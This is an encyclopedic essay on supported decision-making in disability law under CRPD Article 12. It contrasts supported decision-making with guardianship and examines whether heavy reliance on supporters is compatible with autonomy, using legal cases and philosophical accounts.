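# Supported decision-making in disability rights as a model of reliance that enhances autonomy

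## Legal capacity, guardianship and supported decision-making

In supported decision-making, a person with a disability (the supported person) makes their own decisions with help from others (supporters) in understanding, weighing or communicating them. Advocates developed the idea as an alternative to guardianship, under which a court or other authority appoints someone to decide in the person's place. Its main basis in international law is Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD), which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2006. The treaty had 194 parties after Tonga joined in September 2026, according to Disabled World's *UN CRPD Ratification Status by Country*. The United States signed it in 2009 but has never ratified it.

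The idea matters most to people with intellectual disabilities, psychosocial disabilities (those connected with mental health), autism or dementia, because their decisions are the ones legal systems have most often refused to recognise.

### Legal capacity and mental capacity

Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and duties, together with the power to exercise them through acts the law recognises, such as signing a lease, refusing an operation or getting married. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (the Committee), the expert body that monitors the CRPD, divides the concept into two strands in *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, its interpretation of Article 12. Legal standing is being a person in the eyes of the law, someone who can have a birth certificate or apply for a passport. Legal agency is the power to make, change and end legal relationships. A legal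 system can grant standing and withhold agency, for example by letting a woman own a house but ignoring her signature when she tries to sell it. The Committee observes that agency is the strand people with disabilities are frequently denied.

One quarrel in the treaty negotiations was about this point. At the final meeting in 2006, a footnote that nobody had negotiated appeared in the draft, stating that in Arabic, Chinese and Russian the term "legal capacity" meant capacity for rights and not capacity to act. Series and Nilsson (2018) recount in *Article 12 CRPD* that disability organisations regarded the capacity to act as critical, and that delegates removed the footnote after heated talks.

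Mental capacity, unlike legal capacity, refers to a person's decision-making skills, which vary between people, decisions and occasions. Someone may judge a rent sensibly but struggle to understand a pension plan, or manage both on a good day and neither in a crisis. Inclusion Canada's *Position Statement* distinguishes the right to decide (legal capacity) from the ability to decide independently (mental capacity). The Committee holds that a real or perceived deficit in mental capacity can never justify taking away legal capacity. It also denies that mental capacity is an objective, scientific phenomenon, arguing that both mental capacity and the professions that assess it depend on social and political context. The rule does not depend on this much stronger claim, since one can accept that some people find some decisions very hard and still ask why they should therefore lose the legal power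 to decide.

### Guardianship and the grounds for it

Guardianship makes legal capacity depend on mental capacity. An authority finds that a person lacks mental capacity, removes their power to make some or all decisions, and gives it to a relative, a professional or an institution. In *Legal Capacity and Supported Decision-Making*, Latimier (2023) traces guardianship to the Twelve Tables, the Roman code of about 450 BC, which put a "mad person" and his money under the control of his kin to protect the family's assets. European civil codes inherited the model, and colonial rule spread it further.

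Under full (or plenary) guardianship, people lose the legal capacity to make almost any decision. The European Disability Forum (2023), a federation of disability organisations, lists opening a bank account, choosing where to live, buying property and marrying as examples. Under partial guardianship, they lose it only in certain areas, often money or health. In the *2024 JURI EDF Welcome Toolkit* (2024), the Forum counted 12 EU states that allow full removal of legal capacity, nine that have partial guardianship or a similar system, and six that have nearly abolished guardianship but keep exceptions.

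Latimier cites an estimate that about one million people in the Council of Europe's region have lost legal capacity. Rates vary widely between countries. A 2013 study by the non-profit Mental Disability Advocacy Centre found 48 people under guardianship per 100,000 in Ireland and 596 in Hungary. People's ability to make decisions presumably doesn't differ twelvefold between the two countries, so much of the gap must come from their laws and court practices.

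Guardianship is one form of what the Committee calls substitute decision-making. The definition has three features: the person loses legal capacity, even for a single decision; someone other than the person can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will; and the decision-maker follows the person's supposed "best interests" rather than their will and preferences. The 2014 text of *General comment No. 1* joined these features with "and", so a law that let a court impose a decision-maker could have escaped the definition by requiring that decision-maker to follow the person's wishes. The Committee's corrigendum to *General comment No. 1* (2018) changed "and" to "or", so any one feature is now enough.

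Lawmakers and courts have removed capacity on three grounds, and the Committee rejects each of them.

Under the status approach, a person diagnosed with dementia or an intellectual disability is denied the capacity to act in law because of the diagnosis alone. The Committee objects that this is plainly discriminatory, because an impairment must never be a ground for denying legal capacity. Few people now defend the approach openly, since a diagnosis is a poor guide to whether someone can make a particular decision.

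The outcome approach judges a person's capacity by the decision itself. If a man gives away his savings or refuses treatment that his doctors think he needs, the court takes the bad choice as proof that he cannot choose. The Committee objects that people have a right to take risks and make mistakes. Other adults do not lose the power to make decisions when they make ruinous ones.

The functional approach, which is harder to dismiss, tests how a person decides, regardless of their diagnosis or what they choose. England and Wales use a version of it in the Mental Capacity Act 2005. As Latimier describes it, the assessor asks whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. The assessor must consider one decision at a time and must first ensure that the person has had all practicable help. A person who still fails any of the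 four parts because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain lacks capacity for that decision.

The Committee objects to such tests on two grounds. The first is that states apply them in a way that discriminates against people with disabilities. The English proviso supports this objection, because two people may be equally unable to weigh up a loan, yet only the one with an impairment can lose the power to take it. The second is that the tests rely on assessing the inner workings of the mind accurately, and people who fail them are denied a core human right. The point about accuracy has limited force on its own, because courts judge what was in people's minds whenever they try a fraud case. The stronger objection is to denying the right, because even an accurate finding that someone struggles with a decision would not settle whether to take the decision away or help with it.

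### From Canada and Sweden to the treaty

People who had lived under guardianship were the first to make the case for supported decision-making. At the 1991 founding conference of People First of Canada, an association of people with intellectual disabilities, the first resolution members passed called for an end to guardianship (Bach and Kerzner, 2010). The Canadian Association for Community Living, a family-based organisation, set up a task force at around the same time. Its 1992 report, the *Report of the CACL task force on alternatives to guardianship*, described the belief that people can achieve personal autonomy only independently as a common misconception. A coalition of these groups later rejected any test of competence. At a workshop in Calgary in 1993, it showed self-advocates a drawing of two ramps, one representing legislation and the other personal support, by analogy with a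 wheelchair ramp into a building.

Provincial law followed in part. Manitoba recognised supported decision-making in 1996, but only for people with intellectual disabilities, and it kept substitute decision-making as a last resort. British Columbia adopted its Representation Agreement Act in the same year. Under that law, a person can authorise a network of supporters to help with decisions, and to represent them in certain matters, by showing trust in the supporters. The person doesn't have to prove legal competence by the usual criteria, which *From provisions to practice*, a handbook from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, counts among the law's main innovations. The Act came into force only in 2000. Bach and Kerzner attribute the delay partly to a clash with advocates for older people. Many older adults were isolated, had nobody to call on as a supporter, and wanted oversight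 because they feared abuse more than they feared guardianship.

Sweden's model of support grew out of psychiatric care. After a reform of that care in 1995, ten pilot schemes tested the role of personal ombud (*personligt ombud*), according to Länsstyrelserna, the county administrative boards. People with psychosocial disabilities themselves created PO-Skåne, one of the best-known schemes. An ombud is a skilled professional, usually a lawyer or social worker, who takes instructions only from the client and does not work in alliance with psychiatric services, authorities or relatives, according to the Council of Europe's *Personal Ombud Programme*. The ombud begins by making contact and talking with the client, who can take a long time to trust the ombud enough to ask for anything. The ombud then does what the client asks, even if something else looks wiser, a rule that Zero Project's *Personal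 Ombudsmen Enhance Self-Determination* (2019) highlights in its account of PO-Skåne.

State grants spread the service across the country from 2000. By 2025, 351 ombuds worked in 252 of Sweden's 290 municipalities and had 10,561 clients, according to *Lägesrapport om verksamhet med personligt ombud, bidragsår 2025* (Rundlöf Bolin, 2026), the annual review from the National Board of Health and Welfare. Fifty-three per cent of clients came because of dealings with public authorities and 41 per cent because of money troubles. Demand exceeds supply, and 64 per cent of the schemes had waiting times that year.

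International law lagged behind both countries. A UN declaration of 1971 presented guardianship as a right of the disabled person, and principles that the General Assembly adopted in 1991 allowed states to remove legal capacity after a fair hearing. Negotiators drafted the CRPD between 2002 and 2006, and disability organisations took part as the International Disability Caucus. Despite developments in its provinces, Canada's government proposed a clause under which an authority could appoint a "personal representative" for someone unable to exercise legal capacity even with support. Many states liked the clause, but the Caucus rejected it. When the chair asked whether some extreme cases called for guardianship, the Caucus replied that support "ranges from zero to 100 per cent". The chair then asked whether support at 100 per cent was not simply substitution. The Caucus answered, in a reply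 that Series and Nilsson quote, that a need for 100 per cent would become 99, then 98, and so on. This does little to define support, but it shows that the Caucus meant the word to cover even people who could not express a choice at all, so long as they stayed at the centre of the discussion.

The delegates ended the deadlock by leaving the question out of Article 12, which neither explicitly permits nor explicitly prohibits substitute decision-making. In General Comment No. 1, the Committee interpreted the article as requiring the abolition of substitute decision-making, but a number of states and scholars dispute this interpretation.

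### What Article 12 requires

The article has five paragraphs. In plain words:

1. States reaffirm that people with disabilities are persons before the law, everywhere.
2. States recognise that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, in all aspects of life.
3. States must take appropriate measures to give them access to the support they may need in exercising that capacity.
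4. States must attach safeguards against abuse to every measure concerning the exercise of legal capacity, so that the measure respects the person's "rights, will and preferences" and is free of undue influence.
5. States must ensure that people with disabilities can own and inherit property, control their own money and get loans and mortgages as others do, and that nobody arbitrarily takes their property from them.

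Paragraph 3 contains most of what is new. It lets people claim help from the state on the basis of evidence that they find decisions difficult, whereas guardianship treats that evidence as a reason to take the decisions away. The Committee adds that the help must be free or nearly free, that even very high support needs must not be a barrier to it, and that people may refuse it.

### What supporters do

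Catalina Devandas Aguilar's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities* (2017) to the UN Human Rights Council surveys national laws, which generally let a person appoint one or more supporters to help with some or all of these tasks: obtaining and understanding information, evaluating the alternatives and their consequences, expressing and communicating a decision, and carrying it out. In daily life, supporters find forms, explain them in ordinary language, lay out the options, and sometimes interpret speech or gestures that strangers cannot follow. In some countries the supporter also represents the person as a general rule, and Devandas Aguilar warns that support there becomes substituted decision-making in practice.

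Support can come from one trusted person under a signed agreement, a network of friends and relatives, peers who have been through similar things, or an independent advocate such as the Swedish ombud. An advance directive lets someone record their wishes for a time when they may be unable to communicate them. The Committee wants the person to decide in the directive when it takes effect, but in most jurisdictions it takes effect only once the person has been declared legally incapacitated, which reintroduces the old test of capacity. Under co-decision-making, a decision counts only if two people make it jointly. Devandas Aguilar is wary of this because in most jurisdictions the co-decision maker can veto the person's choice in certain circumstances. Support for exercising legal capacity does not always require a supporter. For example, a bank can provide it by printing its terms in a format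 people can understand or by providing a sign language interpreter.

### Opening a bank account

Suppose that Ana, who is thirty and has an intellectual disability, starts work in a laundry and needs an account for her wages.

If Ana is under full guardianship, she can own her wages but cannot make a contract with the bank. Her signature has no legal effect, and a clerk who knows of the court order will turn her away. Her guardian picks the bank, signs the papers and decides whether she gets a card. Ana would like one, but her guardian refuses because he or she thinks Ana would overspend. A kinder guardian might have asked Ana what she wanted and agreed to it, but her legal position would be the same because the guardian could still decide without her agreement.

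Now suppose that nobody has removed Ana's legal capacity and she asks her cousin Luis to help. Luis collects the terms of two accounts and reads them aloud. When he reaches the word "overdraft", he explains that it means the bank lends you money and charges you for it. One account is free but exists only online, while the other has a monthly fee and a branch near the laundry. Luis tells her he thinks the fee is a waste of money. Ana chooses the account with the branch because she wants to be able to talk to a person when something goes wrong.

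At the counter, the clerk addresses Luis. Bach and Kerzner write that third parties often prefer to deal with whoever has come along. Luis passes the question back to Ana. If the clerk has trouble following her speech, Luis repeats what she has said, and this is when he could most easily slip in a view of his own. The bank may also want to know who he is. A formal agreement helps with that, and the Committee asks states to give third parties a way to verify a supporter's identity and to challenge a supporter who seems to be departing from the person's will. Ana signs the contract and is responsible for it, including the monthly fee. Next month she can go back to the branch without Luis, or with somebody else.

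## How relying on supporters can be compatible with autonomy

Ana keeps the legal power to open her account, but someone could grant that and still doubt whether she is autonomous, in the sense of running her life by her own will. Luis found the two accounts, explained them and passed her words on to the clerk. Perhaps the bank has Ana's signature on a decision she could not have made. Defenders of supported decision-making have an answer, which runs roughly like this:

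1. Everyone makes decisions with help.
2. People who need more help than most differ from everyone else only in degree.
3. An autonomous decision must express the person's own will, but the person need not reach it alone.
4. So someone who relies heavily on supporters can decide autonomously.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about will. The two claims about help mainly rule out a double standard, because anyone who thinks that help makes Ana's decision less autonomous must think the same of the decisions they make with help. The conclusion is only that heavy reliance can be compatible with autonomy, and such reliance could still often go wrong.

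### Everyone decides with help

Elyn Saks, a law professor at the University of Southern California, first had symptoms of schizophrenia as a graduate student at Oxford. Silsby (2017) reports in *Giving Mental Health a Voice* that doctors and relatives made Saks's healthcare decisions until she demanded a say in them. Kohn (2021), in *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*, quotes Saks as saying that she has never had an official support plan but makes all her major decisions with family and friends.

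Once, when a 15-day emergency hospital commitment was ending, Saks could either sign in as a voluntary patient or face civil commitment proceedings. It seemed clear to her that she should fight. Her father, who is also a lawyer, urged her to sign, because otherwise she would probably have to report the proceedings on every application to the bar. In her view he was right. She now consults her husband and closest friends, for example about treatment for serious physical illnesses. She talks to her parents nearly every day but leaves them out of these decisions, because she doesn't want to go back to being the child of the family.

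Her father pointed out a consequence that mattered to her and told her what he thought she should do about it, but he left the decision to her. Most people would recognise this kind of help, and Kohn describes supported decision-making as a new label for a nearly universal experience, which includes consulting investment advisers and career counsellors. Enck (2021) makes a similar claim about medicine in the title *Healthcare Decisions Are Always Supported Decisions*. The University of Kansas's *Supported decision making* makes a narrower claim, that all people need support with decisions that are difficult or risky for them. This seems closer to the truth, since most people can make simple decisions, such as what to have for lunch, without help.

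But needing help differs from asking for it. On the traditional view, as Kohn describes it, a capable person may consult others and use what they know but can decide without them. Saks could have ignored her father and still made a decision, though perhaps a worse one. Ana may be unable to choose between two accounts until someone explains what an overdraft is. Pointing out that everyone consults other people therefore does little to show that Ana can rely on supporters and still be autonomous.

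But people need support more often than the traditional view suggests. A patient with a newly discovered tumour cannot list the possible treatments, let alone compare them, without an oncologist. A tenant facing eviction in a country whose language he doesn't speak needs an interpreter. Nobody concludes that they have stopped being autonomous. So the stronger claim, that people can need support and still be autonomous, also holds for at least some decisions in almost every life.

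### Whether the difference is only one of degree

The oncologist supplies the knowledge the patient lacks, and the patient then weighs the options. Some supported people need help with the weighing too. Their supporters remind them what they care about, work out with them which option fits, and help them keep track of their thinking from one day to the next. This help seems different in kind because it is part of the deciding itself. Even if each step from Saks to someone with a profound intellectual disability is small, the steps can add up to a large difference.

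People without disabilities get help with weighing decisions too. A friend who says "you were miserable the last time you lived in a city" is helping someone weigh a move as well as giving them information. Peterson, Karlawish and Largent (2020), in *Supported Decision Making With People at the Margins of Autonomy*, use the example of couples, who rely on each other in their reasoning without either partner becoming less autonomous.

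Peterson, Karlawish and Largent also draw on the social model of disability, which holds that disability arises from a mismatch between a person's abilities and their surroundings. They treat a supporter as a change to the surroundings, comparable to a wheelchair ramp. Kohn suggests that a person may be able to assess options only after someone has helped to identify them or to devise a way of comparing them. If so, testing what people can decide without any help could underestimate what they can decide with support.

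Peterson, Karlawish and Largent accept that the comparison with ramps has limits. No change to the surroundings lets a person in a coma take part in public life. For a patient in a vegetative state, they think it incoherent to suggest that something less restrictive than guardianship is available. They therefore reject the Committee's call to abolish guardianship and keep it as a last resort for people who clearly and consistently cannot decide even with support. One can accept such a limit without basing it on how much help someone needs. Somebody who needs an hour's patient explanation for every choice, but then chooses, can decide with support and so does not meet this condition for guardianship.

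Another difference, which matters more in daily life, is how easily a person can stop relying on a supporter. Saks stopped consulting her parents when she no longer wanted their advice. A man whose only supporter is the sister he lives with cannot drop her so easily, and he may have nobody to tell him if she leaves something out. The Committee accepts that everyone is at risk of undue influence and that the risk may be greater for people who rely on others to make decisions. This too is a difference of degree, but it is large enough to justify protections that Saks does not need when she phones a friend.

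### What makes a decision the person's own

A decision can be a person's own even if they did not reach it alone. A minister who approves a plan that civil servants drafted has still made the decision. A woman who tells her husband to pick the restaurant has decided how they will choose. Peterson, Karlawish and Largent go further and argue that delegating, or even deferring to someone, can itself be an autonomous choice.

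It is harder to show that expressing one's will is enough for autonomy. A four-year-old who demands ice cream clearly expresses her will, but few people would call her demand autonomous. Philosophers have usually required more than this. Peterson, Karlawish and Largent quote a standard list of requirements, which includes being able to reason, resist impulses, imagine an ordered life and carry out one's plans. Many people with dementia or intellectual disabilities don't meet that standard, even when a supporter accurately conveys what they want.

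One reply keeps the demanding standard but allows people to meet it with help. Saks reasoned better about the hospital because she had heard her father, and the reasoning was still hers. But this reply leaves out anyone who cannot meet the standard even with good support, and the consequences for them can be severe. McCarthy and Howard (2023), in *Supported Decision-Making*, discuss a 2007 case in which a US federal appeals court considered surgery for patients with intellectual disabilities who had never had the legal capacity to make medical decisions. The court held that decisions about such patients should rest on a good-faith view of their best interests and not on their known wishes. It reasoned that nobody could determine what they truly wished, although the patients in the case had stated clear wishes about the operations.

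McCarthy and Howard would lower the standard. They argue that we should respect a person's "evaluative perspective", the stable pattern of loves, interests, habits of attention and dislikes that guides how they live. The person need not have examined these attitudes or be able to defend them. A man who has gone to the same allotment every Saturday for ten years, and is distressed whenever someone stops him, has an evaluative perspective that includes the allotment. A passing craving for ice cream would not count, so the child is less of a problem. But "autonomy" now means something less demanding. Following the man's attachments when he moves house respects what he cares about, but it does not show that he governs his own life in the sense philosophers had in mind. The less demanding sense may still be enough for deciding whether those attachments should determine where he lives.

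A further difficulty is that, in practice, supporters can arrange a choice so that the person expresses the will they hope for. For *Supported Decision-Making from Theory to Practice*, Harding and Taşcıoğlu (2018) interviewed disabled people, their supporters and care staff in England and Wales. A brain injury case manager, whom they call Adrian, described a man who said he wanted to shower but had trouble getting round to it. He put it off when staff asked whether it was time, and argued when they told him to do it. So they stood near the bathroom and, as he walked past, asked, "would you like green shower gel or blue shower gel?" He said blue and had a shower. Adrian thought the staff had set things up so that the man made a decision that met his own goals, which he could not have done otherwise.

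Adrian may well be right. The man had said that he wanted to shower, and people use similar tricks on themselves when they put the alarm clock on the far side of the room. Unlike them, however, he did not choose the trick, and the question about gel left out the option of not showering. If he had never expressed any wish to shower, the same question would have been an effective way of getting him to do what the staff wanted, and someone watching from the corridor could not have told the difference.

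The same interviews contain a case that is easier to defend. Julia, a residential care manager, looked after a man who answered "no" to every question beginning "do you want", even when offered a drink. Staff learned to say "come on, we're going to..." instead. He joined in more often, and he still said no when he really didn't want to do something. The new wording avoided triggering a habitual answer and left him able to refuse. Harding and Taşcıoğlu acknowledge that strategies like these raise questions about where support ends and substitution begins. The answer depends partly on what the person wanted beforehand and partly on whether they can still say no, and the choice alone doesn't show either.

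### Relational autonomy

Much of this reasoning draws on relational autonomy, a family of theories holding that autonomy develops through relationships or partly consists in them. A person can accept one of these claims without the other.

On the causal version, relationships affect how well people develop and keep the abilities that autonomy consists of. Parents, teachers and friends teach people to notice what they want, imagine alternatives and stand up to pressure, and a bad marriage can wear these abilities away. Kohn expresses a causal view in describing supported decision-making as a model in which relationships and networks shape individual capacities. A firm individualist can agree with all of this, because autonomy would still consist of abilities inside the person, and relationships would affect those abilities without being part of them.

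On the constitutive version, being autonomous partly consists in having the right kind of relationships. Peterson, Karlawish and Largent defend a view of this sort. They keep the traditional emphasis on rational capacities but hold that several people can share these capacities, so autonomy can rest on a relationship as well as on an individual. They regard a supporter and a supported person as a decision-making unit.

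Suppose Luis emigrates. On the causal version, Ana is now as autonomous about banking as the skills she learned from him allow. On the constitutive version, she loses some of her autonomy when he leaves, even though nothing in her own mind has changed, and regains it when someone suitable replaces him.

If a person will never be able to weigh up a tenancy alone, the causal version does not establish that they are autonomous, because their relationships have not built that ability and perhaps never will. The constitutive version does establish it, for as long as the help lasts. This makes the constitutive version more useful for defending heavy reliance, but also more open to objection.

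A constitutive theorist has to say which relationships can constitute autonomy, because a controlling husband and his wife also make decisions as a close unit. Answering "the ones in which the person is autonomous" would be circular. It is also unclear why a decision that two people reasoned out together belongs to one of them. For example, Ana alone owes the bank its fee, even if a supporter helped her decide. Peterson, Karlawish and Largent reply that the supported person stays at the centre of the relationship and that the autonomy that emerges from it is hers. But they concede that the doctrine of informed consent, which grew out of individualistic ideas of autonomy, may need revision. A doctor would have to judge whether a patient is informed when someone else does part of the understanding.

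The constitutive version makes autonomy fragile, because it depends on who happens to be around. Critics might also object to this, but it seems a fair description of Ana's position. The fragility is also a reason for the duty in Article 12 to provide access to support, since otherwise a person's autonomy would depend on whether they happened to have a relative who could help.

### The supporter as a prosthesis for thinking

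In passages from 2009 that McCarthy and Howard quote, the philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argued that a supporter's reasoning and communicating can carry out part or all of a person's thinking, and the thinking can still be the person's own, because the supporter's ideas don't replace theirs. They compared this support to a prosthetic leg, which does some of the work of a missing leg without taking over from the walker.

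The comparison imposes strict conditions on supporters. They should simulate the capacity that the person lacks, not make up for it with a different one. Silvers and Francis compare this to sprinting, where they defend a rule that permits running blades and forbids wheels. Supporters should keep their own personality out of the result and have no personal investment in the role, so that the decision comes only from the person's perspective. But if one of the person's ideas of a good life turns out to be unworkable, the supporter should energetically look for alternatives instead of just rejecting it.

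An idea from the philosophy of mind makes this account less strange. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that things outside the head can be part of a person's mind if they play the right role in the person's thinking. On this view, a woman with early dementia who relies on a notebook for her appointments keeps part of her memory in the notebook. Peterson, Karlawish and Largent extend the idea to supporters, but warn that a supporter, unlike a notebook, has interests, sometimes a stake in the outcome, and beliefs they might impose on the person they support.

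Kohn argues that supporters' values are likely to influence decisions even if the supporters don't want to influence anyone. Those values affect which facts a supporter thinks are relevant, which options look possible, how the supporter analyses those options, and even how he or she reports the decision to others. Luis told Ana that he thought the monthly fee was a waste of money, and she took that into account and chose the branch anyway. But if there had been a third account, with a higher fee and a personal adviser, and Luis had left the leaflet at the bank because he assumed nobody would want it, Ana couldn't have disagreed with him because she wouldn't have known about the account. A supporter who tries to have no opinions may therefore be harder to resist than one who admits to them.

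McCarthy and Howard object to the aim as well as its feasibility. Races need rules about equipment because runners compete, but nobody loses when a patient makes a better medical decision, so there is no reason to insist that help should mimic solitary thought. Silvers and Francis themselves hold that everyone develops a conception of the good with other people, so it would be odd to offer disabled people a more solitary kind of deliberation than others have. People also often choose a supporter for that person's judgement and affection, which supporters must set aside under the prosthesis account. Saks, for example, wanted her father's opinion as a lawyer. McCarthy and Howard suggest comparing a supporter to an octopus's arm instead of a running blade, since the arm explores with some discretion while a central brain coordinates it.

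An arm with discretion needs limits, and they take theirs from the political idea of non-domination. A supporter dominates someone if the supporter has the power to redirect that person's decisions without responding to the person's concerns and values. Mere involvement is not domination. On their account, a person endorses a decision when:

- the supporter can justify it publicly in terms of the person's evaluative perspective;
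- the person has had an opportunity to contest both the decision and the supporter's authority; and
- nobody can interpret the person as contesting it.

The person must also have regular opportunities to confirm the supporter in the role, and may refuse a particular supporter without giving a reason.

This account fits how people use trusted friends much better than the prosthesis account does. Its weakness is that it relies on an absence of protest. Someone who has spent thirty years in institutions may have learned never to object, and so would appear to endorse nearly anything. McCarthy and Howard partly anticipate this worry. They say that supporters must actively draw out the person's views and possible objections, and that third parties such as doctors or social workers should challenge a justification that doesn't match what they have seen. But if a third party and the supporter cannot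 settle their disagreement, there is still some obligation to defer to the supporter's interpretation, which could leave the supporter in charge when the person is very compliant.

Francis (2021), in *Supported Decisions as the Patient's Own?*, writes that the "thorniest challenge" to supported decision-making is determining whether a decision is really the supported person's own or the result of concealed paternalism or a conflict of interest. The risk that it is not the person's own grows as their capacities decline.

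### From independent to controlled decisions

Kohn places ways of making decisions along a continuum according to how much influence other people have. It runs from independent decisions, which a person makes without being constrained by other people's values, beliefs or preferences, to controlled decisions, which someone else makes without being constrained by the person's own values. Guardianship is usually far towards the controlled end, and full guardianship is closer to it than limited guardianship. Kohn puts successful supported decision-making near the middle.

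That placing may surprise advocates who present support as the opposite of guardianship. Kohn thinks that they tend to compare guardianship as courts and guardians practise it with supported decision-making as it ought to be. In many US states the law now expects guardians to work out what the person would have chosen and, with some exceptions, to choose that. A conscientious guardian who does so could leave more room for the person's values than a domineering supporter would. (Kohn is also a critic of the statutes that give supporters formal legal status, on separate grounds.)

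The continuum measures influence, not autonomy. If everyone decides with help, hardly anyone makes important decisions at the independent end. Saks's father changed the considerations in front of her, which moves her decision towards the middle, but this does not seem to have made her less autonomous. The continuum also does not show who holds the legal power to decide. The kinder guardian who asked Ana what she wanted, and agreed to it, would be quite close to Luis on the continuum, even though only the guardian could have refused.

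### Jack's agreement

A person can also have a say in how supporters influence them, by deciding who may help, with what and how. Peterson, Karlawish and Largent build their model of supported decision-making around these choices. Their example is Jack, an oncologist with mild cognitive impairment from Alzheimer's disease. He manages his own affairs now, but his doctor expects him to develop dementia within three to four years. His husband has died, he has no adult children and he is estranged from his siblings, but he has many friends he trusts.

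The model has three steps. Jack and his friends first identify the areas of life in which he needs and wants support. He names estate planning and a move to a retirement community that offers continuing care. Next they identify the kinds of support. The friends offer to come to meetings, write summaries of them and explain the relevant facts again when he has to decide. Jack accepts, and specifies that he wants Yolanda's help with money and Michael's with housing. Finally they put all this into a formal agreement, so that the friends know what Jack expects of them and outsiders such as his doctors can check whether everyone is keeping to it. They revisit the agreement as his condition changes.

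Yolanda still has her own values under this model, but Jack chose her, knows her and has limited her role to decisions about money. He has used his autonomy to decide whom to rely on and for what, which is more than the prosthesis account requires. One objection is that someone who needs help with decisions may be unable to decide on the agreement itself. Peterson, Karlawish and Largent reply that choosing a trusted helper is simpler than making the decisions the helper will assist with. US law already recognises that some people who cannot make medical decisions at the end of life can still appoint someone to make them. Peterson and colleagues leave open the minimum ability a person needs to enter an agreement.

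Peterson, Karlawish and Largent also leave open when support should give way to someone else deciding for Jack. They consider two existing rules. British Columbia's law does not require a representative to follow the person's current wishes when doing so is not reasonable. A 2015 Irish law requires a co-decision-maker to go along with the person unless serious harm to that person or someone else is reasonably foreseeable. They point out that neither rule binds people without impairments, and suggest that incapacity might be a better trigger. Using incapacity would bring back the functional test that the Committee rejects.

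### Whether good support must build skills

Jack will need more help each year, however well his friends support him. If the purpose of support were to help people manage without it, his agreement would be bound to fail.

There is still a case for building skills. On the causal version of relational autonomy, building skills is much of what relationships contribute. Kohn suggests that young adults who get the chance to learn to make their own decisions may develop abilities they can use all their lives. Peterson, Karlawish and Largent cite evidence that people with acquired brain injuries improved in social cognition when others encouraged them to socialise and solve problems. Skills also protect people, because someone who can read a bank statement is harder to cheat.

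Paragraph 24 of the Committee's General Comment No. 1 says that support should aim to build people's confidence and skills so that they can exercise their legal capacity with less support in future, "if they so wish". This makes reducing support optional. A shopkeeper may use the same accountant for thirty years without learning any bookkeeping, and nobody thinks that the accountant has failed or that the shopkeeper lacks autonomy. Requiring disabled people to work towards self-sufficiency while everyone else could go on relying on others would be unequal. Some people also value the reliance for its own sake. In *I Want to Be Interdependent*, a study by Hyseni, Martinis and colleagues (2026), participants with serious mental illness chose when and how to use support.

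The problem with deferring to the person's wish is that help can shape it. A woman whose mother has handled every form since she left school may sincerely say she is happy with the arrangement without ever having found out whether she could fill in a form herself. The Committee therefore says that governments must train people who receive support so that they can decide when they need less of it, or none. The training should give people the chance to find out what they can do, while leaving them free to keep the help. For example, Luis might hand Ana the terms of the next account and offer to wait while she tries the first page herself. He would still read it aloud if she preferred.

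## Telling a person's own will from a supporter's reading of it

When Luis helps Ana with a bank form, she can tell him what she wants and correct him if he gets it wrong. Other supporters have less evidence of what the person wants. The person may ask for one thing in March and the opposite in May, make sounds that only a parent can understand, or be unconscious. The supporter must then interpret the person's will, and the interpretation may be wrong or reflect the supporter's views more than the person's.

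### Will and preferences

The treaty doesn't define the "will and preferences" that Article 12 protects. The psychiatrist George Szmukler found no definition in the records of the negotiations, so he proposed his own in a forum in *World Psychiatry* (2019). He defines a preference as a greater present liking for one alternative over another, and a person's will as the deeply held, reasonably stable beliefs, values and commitments that govern which desires they act on. The two usually match. For example, a man who values his independence will probably prefer to do his own shopping.

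A person's will and preferences conflict most clearly over advance directives. Suppose a woman who has had several manic episodes writes, while she is well, that doctors should treat her in the next one even if she refuses. When it comes, she refuses. Szmukler would follow the directive, because it expresses her will and the refusal expresses only a present preference. He would do much the same for someone who had written nothing, if friends and relatives could describe the person's values from what that person had said and how they had lived.

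He allows for harder cases. A person's will can change, usually gradually but occasionally all at once, as in a religious conversion. In dementia, where the cause is irreversible, he thinks one could argue that the person is no longer the same one who held the earlier will, and he would decide case by case.

Tilman Steinert, a German psychiatrist who replied in the *World Psychiatry* forum, doubts that anyone can draw the distinction neutrally. He describes a man with delusional depression who believes that he is the devil and can save the world only by dying, and a woman with severe anorexia whose highest value for years has been to eat as little as possible, even if it kills her. To class these wishes as mere preferences, a doctor must either rely on what psychiatry knows about such patients after treatment or assume that they want what most people want. The Committee would reject the first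 because it relies on a diagnosis and the second because it is close to deciding in their best interests. The man presumably had other values before he fell ill, but the woman seems a harder case for Szmukler because, if her illness began in her teens, she may have no earlier adult will to compare with her present one.

The legal scholar Eilionóir Flynn, who defends the Committee's position in the same forum, worries instead that outsiders may mistake a change of mind based on experience for a conflict. Charlene Sunkel, a South African advocate who has schizophrenia, gives an example from her own life. She refused to enter hospital voluntarily, and the people responsible for her care took this as a sign that she could not judge her own interests. She wanted treatment, but not in a hospital where she had already experienced abusive conditions. Her will and her preference agreed, but nobody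 had found out what they were.

Szmukler's distinction is therefore most reliable when the person has drawn it themselves, as in a directive, and much less reliable when someone else has to judge which of the person's wishes are deeply held.

### Best interpretation and best interests

If it is not practicable to determine someone's will and preferences after significant efforts, the Committee requires whoever acts to follow the "best interpretation" of them instead of the person's best interests. Someone applying a best-interests test asks what would be good for the person, and may count the person's wishes as one consideration among several. An interpreter uses what people know about the person's life to work out what they would want.

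Two English cases that Donnelly (2016) discusses in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* show why it matters whether a decision is based on a person's will and preferences or on their best interests. English law includes a person's wishes and feelings in the best-interests test but doesn't specify how much weight they have. Manuela Sykes, who had dementia, wanted to go back to the flat where she had lived for 60 years. The local authority, an independent psychiatrist, her nieces and her religious adviser all thought that, on balance, she should stay in care. The judge let her go home for a month's trial, although he thought it quite likely to fail. In the other case, a man known as RB had consistently wanted to live in the community, but the Court of Appeal kept him confined because he might otherwise injure himself seriously. Neither person's wish was in doubt, so a standard based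 on will and preferences would have favoured home in both cases, while the best-interests test allowed either answer.

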